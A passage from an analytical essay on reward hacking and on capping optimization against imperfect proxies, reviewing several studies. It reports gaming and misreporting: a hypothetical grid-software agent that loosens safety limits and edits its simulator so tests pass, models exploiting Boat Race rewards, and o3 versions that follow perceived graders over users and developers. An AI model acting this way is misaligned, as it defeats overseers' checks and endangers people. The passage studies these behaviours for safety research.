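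Larger tests are of limited help because confirming a very low failure rate takes so many trials. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, a developer needs to run about 300,000 tests and see no failures. For best-of-100, that means generating 30 million answers.

For example, take the earlier best-of-n curve that peaks near n = 1,100, and call the measured gain at its peak one unit. Suppose that one in ten million of the base policy's answers is disastrous, that the proxy ranks these answers above all others, and that each does 100,000 units of damage. Best-of-n returns a disastrous answer about n times as often as the base policy, so the expected harm is about n/100 units.

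| n | Measured gain | Expected harm | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 14 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| 1,100 | 1.00 | 11.00 | −10.00 |

At n = 100, measured quality is still rising, but the expected harm already outweighs the whole gain. The best choice is n = 14, which gives up 22% of the measured gain.

The best cap depends heavily on the size of the damage. If each disaster does 10,000 units of damage, the best n is about 60 and keeps 92% of the measured gain. At a million units, the best n is 3 and keeps 46%. At ten million, even best-of-2 does more harm than good. The curve is flat near its peak, as premise 2 states, but high stakes lower the best cap to where the curve is steep. A developer who overestimates the damage by a factor of ten therefore loses a large part of the available gain, and the measured curve can't be used to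 estimate the damage. A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's, so its designer doesn't need the curve but still has to estimate how much harm the base policy does.

Rare errors of this kind could exist even if developers had a perfect measure of quality. The forum post *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out that a perfect measure may be too expensive to use throughout training. Developers would then train a cheaper reward model. It would be wrong about some unfamiliar situations, and an agent might exploit those errors with catastrophic results. Gao and colleagues measured the same gap between a reward model and its source of labels, in a setting where exploiting the gap did no damage.

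### When full optimization ends in catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that optimizing a fixed objective hard enough usually leads to catastrophe. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, which they call consequentialist. Such an objective lets a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The alternative is to evaluate the agent's actions directly, as when training it to imitate people.

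Their model works as follows:

1. An environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy.
2. The designer's true reward r\* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1.
3. The designer gives the agent a fixed proxy reward r̂, which can depend on r\* but not otherwise on how the environment works.
4. The agent learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

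Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. One is the contemporary value, V₀, which is the best expected true reward that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They treat V₀ as the designer's situation before deploying any AI.

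The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward from fully optimizing a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable, so V̄ is typically far below V₀. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that took random actions would probably not get any code changes accepted.

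The designer could rule out this particular failure after noticing it, but there are too many possible failures to list. Marklund and colleagues make this precise with a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

- I(r\*; r̂) is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, or roughly how many bits about their wishes the designer must convey.
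- p measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. The highest such average is p.
- D(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b.
- σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes an unrelated reward function.

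Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and each outcome has a 1% chance of being attainable. We can model this by sorting all outcomes at random into 100 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in every group to guarantee safety. Identifying a safe outcome takes about 10 bits when one in 1,000 is safe, so doing this for all 100 groups takes about 1,000 bits.

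A designer could easily supply 1,000 bits. But if each outcome had only a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the same calculation would give 10 million bits. A preference label conveys at most one bit, so even the 300,000 comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset would fall far short. But reward models usually start as language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which also contains a great deal of information about what people want.

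Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, because an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They think a proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

These estimates depend on rewards being independent across outcomes, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models do generalize across outcomes, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second version of the bound in which outcomes fall into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same reward, and rewards are independent across categories. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance that an agent can bring about some outcome in a category.

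They argue that this barely helps the coding agent, assuming that the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable. That may hold for narrow categories of nearly identical outcomes. But a broad category such as "the grid keeps working and nobody gets hurt" almost always contains something attainable, so p is close to one and the huge multiplier disappears. Whether a safe objective needs an impossible amount of information therefore depends on how broad a category a reward model can reliably recognize, even in situations unlike its training data, and the theorems do not establish how broad that is.

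The theorems also describe an agent that knows its environment perfectly and fully maximizes a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then deploy systems whose parameters no longer change. Such a system does not explicitly maximize anything in use, and Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when it is safe for future work.

### Goldilocks' Law

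Marklund and colleagues then ask whether a proxy with little information can still be useful if the designer limits optimization. They start with an equal mixture of all policies that tie for best given no information about the environment or the true reward. They multiply each policy's probability by e^(λ × expected proxy reward) and rescale, where λ is the optimization pressure. This is exponential tilting with λ = 1/β, applied to policies instead of answers.

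They prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: for any limit on the information in the proxy, however small, some proxy within the limit and some positive λ achieve more true reward than V₀. The result requires only that some of the tied policies may be better than others.

In the proof, they build the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent noise to each outcome. Making η smaller reduces the information in the proxy. At λ = 0, expected true reward increases with λ at a rate of

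η × (average variance of true value among the tied policies).

This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of optimization must help. Choi and colleagues' formula for human ratings rises at first for the same reason, which is that the proxy covaries positively with true quality.

The law guarantees that a useful cap exists for one carefully constructed proxy, but not for the proxy a developer actually has. Optimizing against Wahi's proxy B, for example, lowers quality from the first step. The proof also doesn't show where the best cap is or how much it improves on V₀, and the law would be true even if that improvement were only a millionth.

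The proof also covers only the beginning of the rise. A separate theorem about full optimization predicts the eventual fall, and the two results describe a single curve only if all policies are equally good before anyone has any information. If some policies are initially worse, the tilted mixture never includes them, but a full optimizer might still choose one. Marklund and colleagues expect the policies to be equally good in many of the cases they have in mind.

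Their analysis agrees with premise 1 but does not support the conclusion that a cap sacrifices little value. They name two common ways to constrain an AI system, keeping it close to a base policy and stopping training early, and acknowledge that such constraints also limit how much value it can produce. They call reducing the risk without this sacrifice an important open problem. They suggest continually updating the proxy while the agent works, with the designer giving feedback and the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Their lower bound applies only to proxies the designer fixes in advance.

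### A scale for catastrophic performance

The same researchers later replaced their two baselines. In Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the upper reference point is the baseline value, V∅, which is the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one is the orthogonal value, V⊥. This is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences and comes from the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

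V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅,

where η, unrelated to the η in Goldilocks' Law, runs from 0 to 1. A robot that knocks over a vase makes things worse than the baseline but barely moves toward the orthogonal value. At η = 1, all the benefits that people have built up are gone.

They illustrate this with a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or empty air. Either would wipe out the city, but neither is designed to build something the player hates. The orthogonal value is therefore much better than the worst possible outcome, which fits the concern that an AI system might destroy things as a side effect of pursuing something else.

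In a small grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero. About 4.1 of the baseline value comes from the present state of the world, and the rest comes from improvements that people would later make. An agent that only froze everything as it is now would therefore be 0.47-catastrophic, almost halfway from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

Marklund and colleagues say that an early version of their previous paper used a different baseline, based on a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal. They now call that definition "problematic" because it relies on facts about what such an agent would achieve. They also observe that the present state of the world contains information about human preferences, since people have shaped it. This casts some doubt on another assumption of the earlier theorem, that the true reward is independent of which outcomes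 are attainable.

The new definition compares outcomes with V∅, the value of a world without the system, but zero on a gold-reward curve is the base policy's average score. A curve that falls below zero therefore shows that the answers are worse than the base policy's, but not that anyone is worse off than if the system didn't exist. For example, people can ignore a bizarre summary of a Reddit post.

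The definition is also limited because it uses expected values, which can hide a small chance of disaster. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of bringing the world down to the orthogonal value and a 99% chance of improving on the baseline. If the improvement is more than about 1% of the distance between the baseline and the orthogonal value, the agent's expected performance is above the baseline, and the definition doesn't count the case as a catastrophe. A designer who wants to keep the probability of disaster low has to limit that probability separately.

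### Would more capable policies follow smooth curves?

Gao and colleagues caution that policies able to manipulate the proxy may bring "phase changes" that break the smooth trends they measured. Quality might then drop without warning, so a developer could tolerate less uncertainty about the cap than if the decline were always gradual.

They cite experiments from 2022 in which Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt gave reinforcement learning agents misspecified rewards and varied the agents' capabilities, including model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, an agent's behavior changed qualitatively once its capability passed a threshold, and its true reward dropped sharply.

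These transitions occurred as capability increased, while the overoptimization curves follow a given policy as it moves away from its starting point, so both findings can be right. A weaker policy may have a smooth curve that doesn't show how a stronger one will behave at the same KL. Gao and colleagues saw no such change, but they compared only two policy sizes.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on simple grid games that DeepMind researchers designed to study AI safety. In the games most relevant here, the agent receives an observed reward, and a hidden reward measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, for example, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track. It receives reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over one tile.

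Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward, with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). In Boat Race, all of them learned to step back and forth. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero, although completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed a similar exploit in another game but didn't prevent it.

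A light KL penalty does not guarantee good behavior. But Çağatan and Zhao did not vary the penalty or plot hidden reward against KL, so their results don't show whether a tighter cap would have helped. A tighter cap probably would not have helped in Boat Race, because the models never tried completing a lap during training. True quality did not rise to a good level and then collapse, so stopping earlier could not have produced a good policy.

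The results do not support a simple rule that more capable models cheat more. Without any training on Boat Race, the reasoning version of the much larger Qwen3-235B completed laps and earned a hidden reward of 48, while GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth. The smaller models also improved steadily in a game where the observed reward matched the designer's goal.

An agent can also earn a high hidden reward by accident. One game tests whether an agent allows an interruption tile to shut it down. The reasoning version of Qwen3 scored highly because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it. A measurement of true quality shows how a policy behaved in the test, but a policy that did the right thing for the wrong reason may behave differently elsewhere.

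One such reason is that a model may do whatever it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies this behavior, which it calls reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

They separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Then they gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often when it believes the leadership cares most about finishing.

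Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided increasingly with the grader over users and developers on harmless matters such as quotation mark style.

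This is a serious problem for premise 3. A developer who uses a trusted judge to find the peak measures how the policy behaves when it expects that judge's approval. If the policy has learned to anticipate judges, the measured curve can keep rising while the policy behaves worse in situations that aren't judged. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may also score well on alignment tests.

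Their results give a reason to limit reinforcement learning that a quality curve would not show, since the tendency grew during training. But they compared stages of training and did not measure KL, so their results don't show where to set a cap. The late version broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty but the company's leadership preferred finishing the task. Even its honest behavior therefore followed the grader rather than the leadership, and may last only as long as the model believes that a grader rewards honesty. The trend also varied between tasks, and nearly all the tests involved coding.

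### Tasks that need something the base policy almost never does

A cap can also lose much more value when the stakes are high. As Marklund and colleagues put it, the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things that humans don't know how to do. A base policy that imitates people will almost never solve such tasks, so limiting departures from it may rule out nearly all the value.

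The next table shows the highest possible chance of producing a solution under three caps, assuming a proxy that scores solutions above everything else.

| Base policy's chance of a solution | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Best-of-1,000 | KL budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a billion | 39% |

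Suppose a solution is worth a million ordinary answers and the base policy finds it once in a trillion attempts. The quantilizer's chance of finding it is then worth about 0.0001 ordinary answers per attempt, so the cap gives up almost all of the solution's value. The average curves for chat and summarization don't show this loss, because the base policies in those experiments could already produce reasonable answers to most prompts.

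The KL budget gives up much less, but it would allow the same increase in probability for a rare disaster that the proxy rated just as highly. None of these caps can separate brilliant rare answers from terrible ones, since they depend only on probabilities and proxy scores. Where a program can check answers exactly, a designer has less reason to accept the loss from a cap. Nobody has such a checker for a new drug or an economic policy, and a mistake there could do great harm.

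In practice, a cap gives up only what stronger optimization would have found. A training run that samples a million answers has about a one-in-a-million chance of including a solution that the base policy produces once in a trillion attempts. Reinforcement learning can reach such a solution only through intermediate improvements that the proxy also rewards. The models in Boat Race never found the lap-completing policy, even under a light penalty. The loss from a cap may therefore be small on tasks where ordinary training would fail without one.

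A designer can also divide a difficult task into steps. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that makes six choices in a row can make a particular sequence up to a trillion times more likely, which is enough to reach the rarest solution in the table. Harmful sequences can become more likely by the same factor, so people would have to be able to inspect the steps and notice such a sequence before it is complete.

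A cap also sacrifices less performance as base policies improve. If a newer model solves the same problem once in 100 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could in principle solve it every time. This works well if the improvement comes from better training data. If it comes from heavy reinforcement learning against an imperfect proxy, the new base policy may already exploit the proxy's errors, and a cap defined relative to that policy would treat the exploits as normal behavior.
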